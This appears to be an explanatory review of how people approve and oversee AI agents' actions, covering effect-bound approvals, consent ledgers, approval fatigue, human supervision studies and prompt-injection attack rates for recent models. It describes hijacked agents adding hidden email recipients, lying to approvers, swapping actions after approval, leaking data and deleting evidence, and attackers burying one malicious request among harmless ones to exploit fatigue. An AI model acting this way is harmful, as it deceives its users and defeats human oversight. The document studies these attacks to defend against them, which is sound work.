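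The comparison with the label summary is also less controlled than the paper suggests. Irshad and colleagues describe the two simulated users as identical except for the information they received, but one searched for alarming words and the other obeyed a warning. The evidence for the final comparison is also thin. They credit it with stopping an attack that changed the recipient after approval, but leave systematically testing changing pages to future work.

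The software cannot always determine the real action by reading the form. It recognizes recipients and amounts largely by the names of the form's fields, such as "payee" or "total", and the page's author chooses those names. A hostile page might use unfamiliar names, or submit only a reference number and have its server fill in the rest. The confirmation card should be more reliable on a real bank's website, where the bank decides what each field means.

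### Binding an approval step by step

European payment rules already require approvals to be bound to specific payments. When someone authorizes a remote payment with a code, the code must be linked to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and a change to either must invalidate the code. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) extends this principle to any consequential action by an agent and calls it effect binding.

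In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent is under an attacker's control and adds a blind copy to a stranger. Their system handles the request in five steps:

1. **Fix the exact action.** A gateway, which is a program on a separate machine that the agent cannot control, receives the proposed command. It records the tool, every recipient and every other detail in a standard form, and rejects any field it does not recognize. This prevents the agent from adding a detail that the approval does not cover.
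2. **Display the action from that record.** The gateway writes the approval card itself. It lists both recipients in the title, exposes invisible characters and puts the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. This prevents the agent from describing the email without mentioning the copy.
3. **Collect the answer where the agent cannot reach.** The user approves on their phone with a passkey, a credential stored on the device. This prevents the agent from answering its own question. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes how text injected into a page makes browser agents authorize access that their task never named.
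4. **Execute only a match.** The gateway runs the action it stored, not whatever the agent sends next. If the agent resubmits the command with different details, nothing runs. This prevents a substitution after approval.
5. **Use the approval once.** The approval expires after a set time, and the gateway marks it as used when the action runs. This prevents one approved payment from becoming two.

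The match relies on a digest, a short code computed from the full record of the action. If d is the approved action, d′ is the action about to run and H is the function that computes the digest, the gateway requires

H(d′) = H(d).

Changing any detail of the action changes its digest, and finding two different actions with the same digest is not feasible in practice. The passkey signs a value computed from the digest, so the signature cannot authorize another action.

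An exact match is not always enough, because the user can withdraw an approval, or the facts behind it can change, before the action runs. Dana might approve the $300 chair and then withdraw her approval while the agent is still filling in the address. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service making the change check, as part of the same operation, that the approval is still in force and that the facts behind it still hold. In one test, three models went on to publish 12 software updates after someone had withdrawn the approval. A service that checked only whether the files had changed accepted all 12, and one that also checked the approval accepted none.

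#### What each part contributes

Kodathala and colleagues audited ten toolkits for building agents. In eight approval mechanisms, they could measure binding, which is whether the action that runs must be the one that was approved. Three mechanisms resisted changes after approval, one resisted only some changes, and four let someone change what would run.

Binding each approval to a specific action had the clearest effect. In scripted attacks, when approvals did not name an action, the agent could always change the details or reuse the approval. None of these attacks succeeded against the full system.

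The benefit of a trusted display depended on the approver. When the agent lied about its action, attacks succeeded 54% of the time if the approver saw only the agent's description. With the trusted display, the rate was 3% for a simulated approver who compared the display perfectly with the task. The display made no difference for a simulated approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it appeared, but removing the explanation reduced the rate to 5%. Leaving the explanation out seems the safer default.

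Some products already use a language model as the approver, so Kodathala and colleagues also tested 15 current models in that role. The models refused 30% of attacks when given the agent's description and 98% when given the card. In the blind-copy example, all 15 approved the request when given the description but refused it when given the card. When given the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. These experiments had no human participants either, so they do not measure how often people would catch the same attacks.

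Asking for confirmation on a phone gave no measurable benefit over a trusted card on the agent's own computer, as expected, since the experiments never compromised the computer's display. A phone would help more against the malicious extensions and local programs described earlier.

Convenience features can weaken confirmation. The system lets the user tick "allow similar" so that one approval covers several later actions within set limits. With a simulated approver who sometimes approved without reading, this option raised one attack's success rate from 30% to 70%, because each careless approval also covered later actions.

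### Why a click is harder to bind

Kodathala and colleagues tested structured commands. A command to send an email includes the recipient, subject and attachment, so a gateway can record and compare them. A click at (450, 320) contains only two coordinates. As Liu and colleagues observe, the click has no meaning without the screenshot, and rules written for tool names and inputs cannot be used to interpret it.

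Tying an approval to click coordinates would not guarantee the outcome, because the screen may change before the click. Even if the agent clicks the right button, the result depends on its earlier actions. Clicking "Send" sends whatever the agent typed to whichever recipient it selected.

Binding a click therefore requires information from the application. For a browser, Santos-Grueiro lists the page version, the element's identity, the operation and a digest of the data it will submit. A browser can obtain much of this, as it does for the Verifiable Action Card. A desktop application may not expose what its buttons do or what data they will send.

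*Tactile* (2026) offers a partial remedy for desktops. It gives the agent a list of identified objects to choose from, with a record of how the software found each one. But if the software can find only text on the screen, it still clicks the middle of that text.

Irshad and colleagues argue that their approach would work for most computer-use agents, because it needs only a way to determine the real action and a trusted place to display it. Determining the real action is the difficult part for an agent that clicks at coordinates. They tested one browser agent that selects elements from the page's structure and left screenshot-based agents to future work.

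A more practical solution is to replace the consequential click with a structured command. Dana's employer could tie approvals to the separate email tool suggested earlier, as long as the agent has no other way to send email. The agent could still click to search and read.

### Effects beyond the approved command

Binding an approval to a specific command does not necessarily limit the command's side effects. Wang built a token that ties an approval to the user, agent, session and exact command. In tests, the token stopped a second agent from using the first one's approval, but it made no significant difference to problems like the script that saved extra files. In that case, the command matched the approval exactly, and the extra change happened only after the command started.

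Another approach is to inspect the result before making it permanent. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, which collects the lasting changes an action makes in a controlled environment and compares them with what the application approved. For example, an approved database update might also create an unapproved notification. In a test on 206 business tasks, EffectMatch accepted every correct result and blocked every incorrect one. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents. The software runs a command, gives a language model a report of the command's effects and keeps the result only if the model allows it.

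These methods require holding changes back, which is feasible for files and a company's own database but not for a sent email. For actions like sending an email, the confirmation has to describe the effects in advance.

### Harmless steps that complete something forbidden

A request can be accurate, and the action can match it exactly, while the result still violates the user's instructions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give this example:

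1. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor the summary totals only.
2. A note from a vendor contains injected instructions, and the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
3. The agent asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

The auditor is an approved recipient, the agent is allowed to send email, and the file name is unremarkable. But the file contains data the user said not to send, and the request doesn't show this. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure, in which an action that is permitted on its own completes something the user forbade.

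Their remedy, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, keeps its own record of what the agent reads, writes and shares, and does not rely on the agent's account. When the agent creates a file z′ from sources z₁ to z_k, the software carries over the history L of every source:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(z_k)

The new file's history therefore includes everything in its sources' histories. Renaming the invoice data or copying it through several files does not remove the record of where it came from.

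The approval request then shows the user's original restriction word for word, followed by the exact action awaiting approval. It also states the combined consequence, which is that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The user can open the recorded events behind this statement. The request does not label the action a violation, so the user has to compare the consequence with the restriction.

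#### The experiment with 80 people

Unlike the two approval systems discussed earlier, this one was tested with people. Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each person decided whether to approve 12 actions, half of which were unsafe.

| What the request displayed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
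|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a log of earlier events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last two interfaces contained the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of how the information was organized. After adjustment for differences such as task type, the consequence statement reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points. The 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it is unclear whether the statement helped.

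Most of the total drop came from giving people more information. Showing the exact action instead of a short description accounted for 11.7 points, and adding the restriction and the log for another 10.8. This is some evidence that accurate confirmations help real people, although each interface had only 20 participants. Even with the best interface, people approved nearly a quarter of unsafe actions. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with the consequence statement and 7 of 30 with the log.

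The setting also differed from everyday use. Participants judged prepared scenarios in which every second request was unsafe, whereas real users might see hundreds of harmless requests before an unsafe one and by then have stopped reading closely.

#### When the summary itself is wrong

The participants always saw correct statements of the consequences, but in a real product, monitoring software has to work these out and can make mistakes. Hossain and colleagues tested their software separately at 120 points where an agent was about to violate a restriction. It recognized 107 of the violations, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for the other six. It also raised five false alarms at 120 points where the agent's action was legitimate.

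Its accuracy depended on complete records. It recognized 86.2% of violations that built up over several steps when it had full records, and 63.8% when some were missing. This matters for computer-use agents because copying text between windows leaves a trail of clicks and keystrokes rather than a clear record that one file came from another.

An accurate file history can also mislead the user. A legitimate file of totals comes from the same invoice rows as the forbidden copy, so a statement that mentions only the source could lead the user to reject the legitimate file. To tell the two files apart, the software needs a record of whether the agent added up the rows or copied them.

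A falsely reassuring summary can be more dangerous than no summary, because a user who is told that the attachment contains only totals has less reason to open it. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but incorrect summary could encourage the uncritical trust in automation that their design is meant to reduce. They propose a study with deliberately wrong summaries but have not run one. To guard against such errors, their design links each statement to the recorded events and shows where evidence is missing. The links help only if users open them, and they cannot reveal an event that the software failed to record.

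The same monitoring software can block actions without asking anyone. When it blocked every violation it detected and every case it could not resolve, one agent completed 6 unsafe actions in 120 attacks, down from 52, and 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104. With incomplete records, however, only 76.7% of legitimate tasks were completed. Hossain and colleagues suggest blocking clear violations and sending unresolved cases to a person, with a statement of what evidence is missing.

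## Whether people notice a bad action when asked

Even when a confirmation request describes the exact action that will run, the user may approve it without thinking. Someone whose agent has asked forty sensible questions in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely. This decline in attention over repeated requests is called approval fatigue.

Inattention to security prompts predates AI agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research on security warnings, including those in browsers, which found that people pay less attention to a warning after seeing it repeatedly, an effect psychologists call habituation. Studies of Android permission screens also found that users paid them limited attention and had trouble understanding them.

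Salerno and colleagues cite a similar figure for Claude Code, whose users approve 93% of its permission requests. Careful users could also approve this many, because a good agent mostly asks to do reasonable things. To learn whether people notice a bad action, researchers have to know which actions are bad.

### Supervising Operator

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the study closest to everyday use of a computer-use agent. The researchers gave 22 adults 16 tasks on purpose-built pages that imitated sites such as Amazon, Instagram and YouTube, with one deceptive pattern on each page. Each participant did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, in an order that varied between participants. The researchers did not tell them the study was about deceptive patterns.

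In the oversight tasks, participants watched a recording of Operator working, with a text description of its plan beside the video. They could pause the recording, and these pauses stood in for Operator's requests for confirmation. Letting the recording continue counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as refusal.

Averaged over the 16 tasks, participants avoided 72% of the patterns when working alone and 85% when overseeing Operator. The paper claims an improvement in 14 tasks, but its published avoidance rates rose in only ten. They stayed at 100% in four and fell in the other two.

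Much of this success may be due to the agent rather than the supervisor. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 patterns. If the recordings went the same way, a supervisor who paid no attention would also have avoided those 11. The other five tasks are a better test of supervision, because in those Operator stopped and asked the user what to do.

| Pattern at which Operator stopped to ask | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
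|---|---|---|
| A preselected setting that assumes consent | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| A confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information in disguise | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| An optional account that looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Across these five tasks, the average rose from 33% to 54%, so supervision helped, but people still let nearly half of the patterns succeed. Each rate comes from about 11 people, so one or two of them could account for the decline in the last row. Still, a pause plausibly does little there. Participants working alone often accepted registration because so many websites require it, and a request for confirmation doesn't help someone who sees nothing wrong with the action.

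Participants often avoided a pattern without recognizing it, because they ended the task as soon as Operator did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. They lost nothing by stopping, since they had no use for the products. Dana needs a chair, so she would have more reason to let the agent continue. Participants did almost always examine the agent's action when it explicitly asked, for example before placing an order. But each supervised only eight tasks, too few to show whether that care would last.

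#### What supervision cost in attention

Supervisors tended to check only what the agent had chosen or opened. Four participants said they had considered only the item Operator selected, and two inspected only the browser tab it had opened. One participant accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then returned to the page and realized they might be too small. Another had not seen the other products.

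The screen layout added to the difficulty. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which took attention they could have given to the page. One assumed that it had picked the cheapest product.

Tang and colleagues also asked participants after each task whether they had noticed anything manipulative. Participants said no after 66% of supervised tasks and 59% of tasks they did alone. This difference is weak evidence of reduced awareness, because it could be due to chance and the agent's route may have exposed supervisors to fewer manipulative elements. The interviews provide better evidence that people's attention narrowed.

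One participant suggested that the agent present its top three choices and let the user decide. Dana would find it harder to overlook the alternatives if the agent listed three chairs with their prices than if it asked her to approve a single chair. Tang and colleagues did not test this design.

#### Why recordings matter

Tang and colleagues used recordings to avoid long waits and to make the agent behave the same way for everyone. But waiting is a large part of real supervision. Someone whose agent takes ten minutes to compare chairs will probably read email in the meantime and return only when a request appears. The participants watched short runs during a video call with a researcher, so they were probably more attentive than people at home.

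The recordings could also make supervision look worse than it is, because participants could approve or abandon a task but not uncheck a box and return control to the agent, as users of the real Operator could. The study also used fictional personal data and only one deceptive pattern per page.

### Checking finished work

A user can check an agent's work at the end instead of watching it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Several said they checked less after a run of good results or when they were in a hurry. Some knew they were doing this, while others realized it only after an obvious failure, such as a citation to a nonexistent article.

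In a controlled study, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed an automatic check in another two. In the remaining two, it passed the check but was wrong (a silent defect). In one of these, the code was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functionality.

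Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

They had not simply skipped the checking. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond the required check:

- In 40 tasks, they examined a risk that was relevant to the task. In most of the others, they repeated the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code.
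- In 35 tasks, their examination produced evidence of the defect.
- In 30 tasks, they recognized what the evidence meant.
- In 26 tasks, they then fixed the defect. Participants fixed two more by other means.

A record that someone opened a file or ran a test therefore doesn't show that they could have caught the error. Time spent on the task was a better sign. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. A user who answers a confirmation request in a few seconds has no time to open files or run tests, so the request has to contain the evidence the user needs.

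Programming skill also helped. The six beginners in Python resolved 17% of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers resolved 57%, although these groups are small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Working with a compromised agent

In both of those studies, participants knew they were supposed to judge the agent's work. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice an attack when they are concentrating on their own task. They recruited 303 people online, most of whom were well educated and used AI frequently. Each person completed three tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. For example, an email assistant leaked private information and deleted the evidence, and a travel assistant favored one company by inflating a competitor's price.

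The researchers compared three warnings and later asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual.

| Warning | Noticed something, or were unsure |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every response | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task when the agent's output was suspicious | 25.0% |

Participants had to acknowledge the alert before continuing, but three-quarters reported nothing unusual. Across the study, only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Knowing that a task was risky did not help much either. Participants rated a medical task as the most serious but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it.

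The ranking of the warnings is plausible, but the differences between them are less certain than they look, because the paper describes three groups of about 100 people while its results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. The study also asked people what they had noticed, rather than asking them to approve a specific leak or payment. A clear request for approval might have helped more people notice the bad action.

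Li and colleagues also conclude that technical experts can be more vulnerable because they trust the agent's process. When the notice came at the start, experts spotted 6.8% of attacks and other participants spotted 9.6%. That gap is small, and it conflicts with the programming study, where skill helped. Expertise may help people who know they are looking for errors in the work but do little for those who have no reason to suspect the agent.

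These results cast doubt on OpenAI's estimate of how much confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes. The estimate holds only if users catch nearly every mistake shown to them, and no group in these experiments came close when the problem was hard to see. Ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong date in a reminder, may be easier to notice, but OpenAI has not published a test with people that shows this.

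### What happens with coding agents

Much of the evidence from real use comes from coding agents, because they have many users and ask for permission often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents mishandling files. The reports covered confirmed losses and leaks, as well as demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm.

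User review contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. It was therefore more common for nobody to look at the request than for someone to look and misjudge it.

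Public reports show how approval fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because they overrepresent dramatic failures and omit sessions where a person stopped a bad action.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use coding agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests were so similar.

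People stayed more careful about some requests than others. In the survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. These are self-reports, so the true level of care is probably lower. In another question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the smaller share who said they read them carefully.

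Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference. Someone may click "Allow" fifty times because of a deadline. Software that learns from those clicks, as some proposed permission systems would, could count fatigue as consent and stop requesting approval for actions the user never considered.

The effect of repetition probably carries over from coding tools to graphical interfaces, since it also appears with browser warnings and phone permissions. The temptation to switch the requests off probably does too, because Claude in Chrome also offers that choice. The rates probably don't carry over, because some bad actions may be easier to notice in a graphical interface. Dana can see at a glance that a price of $480 is over her $300 limit, whereas even a developer may struggle to work out what a long command will do. But developers can often find a mistake by running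 tests, while Dana has no test that would show her an email went to the wrong person, and her agent's actions can be harder to undo.

### When asking more often makes a system less safe

If each request reduces the attention left for the next, an agent that asks too often can cause more harm than one that asks selectively. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, expresses this as a model. Let ℓ be the number of requests a reviewer has already handled. The probability r that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

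r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s · max(0, ℓ − C)).

The capacity C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before attention begins to decline. Beyond C, the probability falls by s with each additional request until it reaches a minimum, r_min. Turan sets s at 0.02 and r_min at 0.2, and tries several values for C.

Suppose that Dana's agent takes 200 actions in a day, ten of them harmful. She catches every harmful action among the first 25 approval requests, which is her capacity. Her chance of catching one falls to 60% by the 45th request and is 20% from the 65th onward. One version of the agent asks her about the 20 actions that look riskiest, which include eight of the ten harmful ones. The other version asks about all 200, with the harmful actions spread evenly through the day.

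| | Asks about 20 actions | Asks about all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions shown to Dana | 8 | 10 |
| Average chance that she catches one | 100% | 38% |
| Harmful actions she stops | 8 | 3.8 |
| Harmful actions that run | 2 | 6.2 |
| Time spent answering, at 10 seconds each | About 3 minutes | About 33 minutes |

The selective agent runs two harmful actions without asking Dana, but she stops the rest. The other agent asks her about every action, and she misses most of the harmful ones.

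The result depends on how well the agent selects risky actions and how quickly its users tire, so choosing between the two designs requires measuring both. Asking about everything would be safer if the selective agent recognized only three of the ten harmful actions, because the other seven would run. It would also be safer if Dana's attention never fell below 90%, because then only about one harmful action would get past her.

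Turan applied the model to 125 actions by a coding agent, about two-thirds of which were dangerous. With a capacity of 25, the best policy requested confirmation for 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Requesting confirmation for every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Larger capacities changed the figures but not the basic pattern.

This is a simulation, not an experiment on people. Turan assumed that reviewers tire and chose how quickly, and the conclusion follows from that assumption. The model also starts with a perfect reviewer, although the human studies suggest that even attentive people miss a lot. The simulation is still useful because the earlier formula for when an agent should ask treated the chance of noticing an error as fixed, while every unnecessary request may lower that chance for later requests.

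An attacker could exploit the same decline by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions when the policy asked for approval of 88% of routine actions, but began to succeed only after about 100 when the policy asked for approval of 26%. A hostile website might similarly give the agent many minor reasons to ask for approval before introducing the malicious action, although Turan did not test websites.

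### Remedies for inattention

Few of the proposed remedies have been tested directly with people who supervise agents. The table separates what the studies tested from what they only suggest.

| Remedy | Tested on people? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer requests | Not directly | Habituation research, practitioners' accounts and Turan's model |
| Approval of a plan first | Not for catching bad actions | People preferred checkpoints during a task to one at the end |
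| Planted test errors | Not as a remedy | People caught more defects just after a visible failure |
| Breaks and rotation | No | Argument from research on automation |
| Review afterwards | Yes, but not compared with approval beforehand | People fixed 39% of silent defects |
| Alerts that interrupt | Yes | 25% noticed something, against 8.6% with one notice |

Reducing the number of requests has the strongest reasoning behind it, but none of these studies compared how many bad actions were caught by people given few requests and people given many. In the nearest test, an experiment by Yan that Salerno and colleagues describe, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that users wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which brought the requests back. They also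 explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. Removing requests for harmless, reversible actions seems safer than expecting users to write a complete policy.

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one. This should help when the agent has misunderstood the request, such as when Dana asked for a desk chair and the plan mentions a dining chair. It can't reveal a preselected delivery charge, because the agent writes the plan before it reaches the checkout. The plan may also influence the person who judges it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own. It also reports that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. Approving a plan is therefore a poor substitute for a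 confirmation at payment. The preference for checkpoints during a task comes from a study of 48 people by Zhou and colleagues, also summarized by Salerno and colleagues, which doesn't show whether people notice bad actions.

Planted test errors are harmless bad requests that the software inserts to check whether the user is paying attention. A user who approves one is corrected immediately, and nothing runs. Dissanayake and colleagues did not test planted errors, but their results suggest how they might work. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, but if the effect fades that quickly, the software would have to plant errors so often that they became a burden.

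Feedback may have a longer effect. After three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51% in the next three. Every participant received the feedback, so practice could explain some of this improvement. Their confidence did not become more accurate. Users who miss a planted error should therefore be told exactly what they missed, because a general warning to be careful gives them nothing new to check.

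Mitchell and colleagues recommend training people to recognize fatigue and rotating them between supervising and other work. They also recommend deliberate friction, meaning pauses that make the user think at important moments. They argue for these measures but don't test them in the paper. Rotation could suit a company where several employees review agents' requests all day. Dana works alone, so she could instead extend the earlier suggestion about draft emails and have the agent save all its non-urgent requests for later. Turan's model can't be used to estimate how much this would help, because a reviewer who becomes tired in the model never recovers.

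Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people who hand over a task for long enough may lose the skill needed to judge it, a problem that a short break would not solve. They draw on research on automation going back to 1983, when Bainbridge argued that automating a job leaves its operator less prepared to step in when something goes wrong. An office manager who hasn't compared suppliers for a year may no longer know that a price is unusually high. Doing some orders by hand would preserve that knowledge but would use up some of the time the agent saves.

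Reviewing an agent's changes afterwards avoids interruptions and lets the user judge them all together. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that shows the agent what each command did and holds the agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked appropriate to the agent, but YoloFS still held them, so the user would have a chance to reject them. The results don't show whether a person would notice the damage. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS needed fewer interactions with the user than agents with the usual setup and completed as many tasks.

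The same approach could work for changes to a document, a calendar or a shopping basket. YoloFS still prompts the user before the agent reads a sensitive file, because reviewing the action later cannot make a leaked password secret again. Payments and emails to strangers also need approval in advance, and the user is more likely to read those requests if the agent has not already asked about everything else.

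## Testing an agent before it is deployed

Dana's employer needs to know what mistakes her agent makes before it can decide which actions need approval. Developers publish some evidence, mostly as attack success rates. But they measure these rates in their own test setups, and every employer has different websites, accounts and confirmation steps. A company therefore has to interpret the published figures and then test the agent in the setup it plans to use.

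### What an attack success rate measures

Two tests of the same agent can give very different attack success rates because they define success differently. A test that counts an attack as successful as soon as the agent opens a private file would give a higher rate than one that counts it only if the data reaches the attacker.

The rate also depends on whether the testers count attempts or scenarios. In a browser test that Anthropic published in 2025, the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and 1.4% of all attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. That rate doesn't show how many environments were vulnerable. If the successes were spread evenly, the attacker would get through at least once in every environment. If they all came from environments where every attempt worked, only about one environment in seventy would be vulnerable.

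An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to what the agent does, as a determined criminal would. A fixed list of old attacks makes tests easier to repeat and their results easier to compare, but as models improve, their scores become too similar to distinguish them. OpenAI has retired two of its prompt injection tests for this reason.

Safeguards can matter as much as the model. In the same 2025 browser test, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time with the improved safeguards on. A company that builds its own agent around a model needs to know which of the model developer's safeguards it will get.

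Testers should report an agent's attack success rate alongside the share of ordinary tasks it completed under the same settings, because an agent that does nothing would also have an attack success rate of zero.

### From one attempt to many

A low rate per attempt can still be a high risk if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

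1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a 1% chance per attempt and 100 attempts, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The second calculation concerns tests in which no attack succeeds. Suppose an agent resists 100 independent attacks. The true success rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure might not appear in 100 trials. The usual upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which 100 trials without a success would happen only 5% of the time:

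(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.03.

If an attack fails in all of 100 trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a success.

Real attempts are seldom independent. The table compares published results with the first formula's predictions, based on the success rate of a single attempt. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 5 from The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). Gray Swan is a security company that tests AI systems.

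| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The reported rates are lower mainly because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that attacks never work in half of the scenarios and have a 2% chance per attempt in the other half. The average chance per attempt is still 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker will have succeeded in about 43% of scenarios, compared with 63% if every scenario had a 1% chance. Repeating nearly the same attack also adds little, because it tends to fail for the same reason each time. An attacker who learns from each failure can raise the rate.

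This also makes a test with no successful attacks less reassuring. A hundred runs on one web page show how the agent handles that page, and the 3% limit does not apply to pages with a different design. Ten runs on each of 30 different pages are more informative than 300 runs on one.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in the card. The company's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), describes the model as much less likely than recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed its boundaries. However, Anthropic also found that Opus 5.5 was more likely than previous models to follow certain malicious instructions, and in agent tests without production safeguards, it refused malicious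 requests less often than any other model evaluated.

Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better, so the older model's figures give a rough idea of the newer one's resistance to prompt injection. Anthropic wrote that Opus 5's agent safety improved most over Opus 4.8's in resisting prompt injection during coding, computer use and browser use. In the browser test, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time without safeguards and none succeeded across 129 scenarios with them, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and The Space Lab. The safeguards are part of auto mode and work much like those in Claude in Chrome.

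This result does not fully support the article's title. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent will face, the true rate could be as high as 2.3%, and a developer's test set is not a random sample. The two percentages may also measure different things. The 3.7% probably refers to individual attempts rather than scenarios, because four successes in 129 scenarios would be 3.1% and five would be 3.9%.

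OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, is significantly more resistant to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Two results in the system card support this. In the internal test, Sol resisted 96.23% of attacks and Astra resisted 99.79%. In Gray Swan's test of 1,810 attacks across coding, tool use and computer use, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra.

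The Gray Swan result is probably a better guide than the internal test to how Astra would handle unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI based the internal test on GPT-Red, the automated attacker it had used to train Astra to resist attacks, so the test resembled Astra's training. The 8.5% figure was measured with safeguards enabled, so it is more relevant to the released product but less informative about the model alone.

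Astra's 8.5% is not directly comparable with the 2.0% that Opus 5 scored over 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test, because the tests differ. Anthropic's comparison used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% there, seven percentage points below the 27.0% that OpenAI reported. Comparisons within each test are more reliable. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8's 5.5%, and Astra improved on Sol.

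Comparisons with 2025 are even harder. The earlier Gray Swan result for Opus 4.5 used 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and there is no evidence that the attacks were the same as in 2026. The browser tests also differ in how they report success, so the fall from 1.4% for Opus 4.5 to zero for Opus 5 is consistent with progress but is not a measure of it.

Someone deploying a computer-use agent should look for test results on graphical interfaces, because coding results are a poor substitute. VentureBeat reports that one attack on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. On a graphical interface, the chance of success by the 200th attempt was 57.1% even with safeguards. Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and newer models have improved. Gray Swan's overall figures combine coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, so a weakness in one of them may not be visible.

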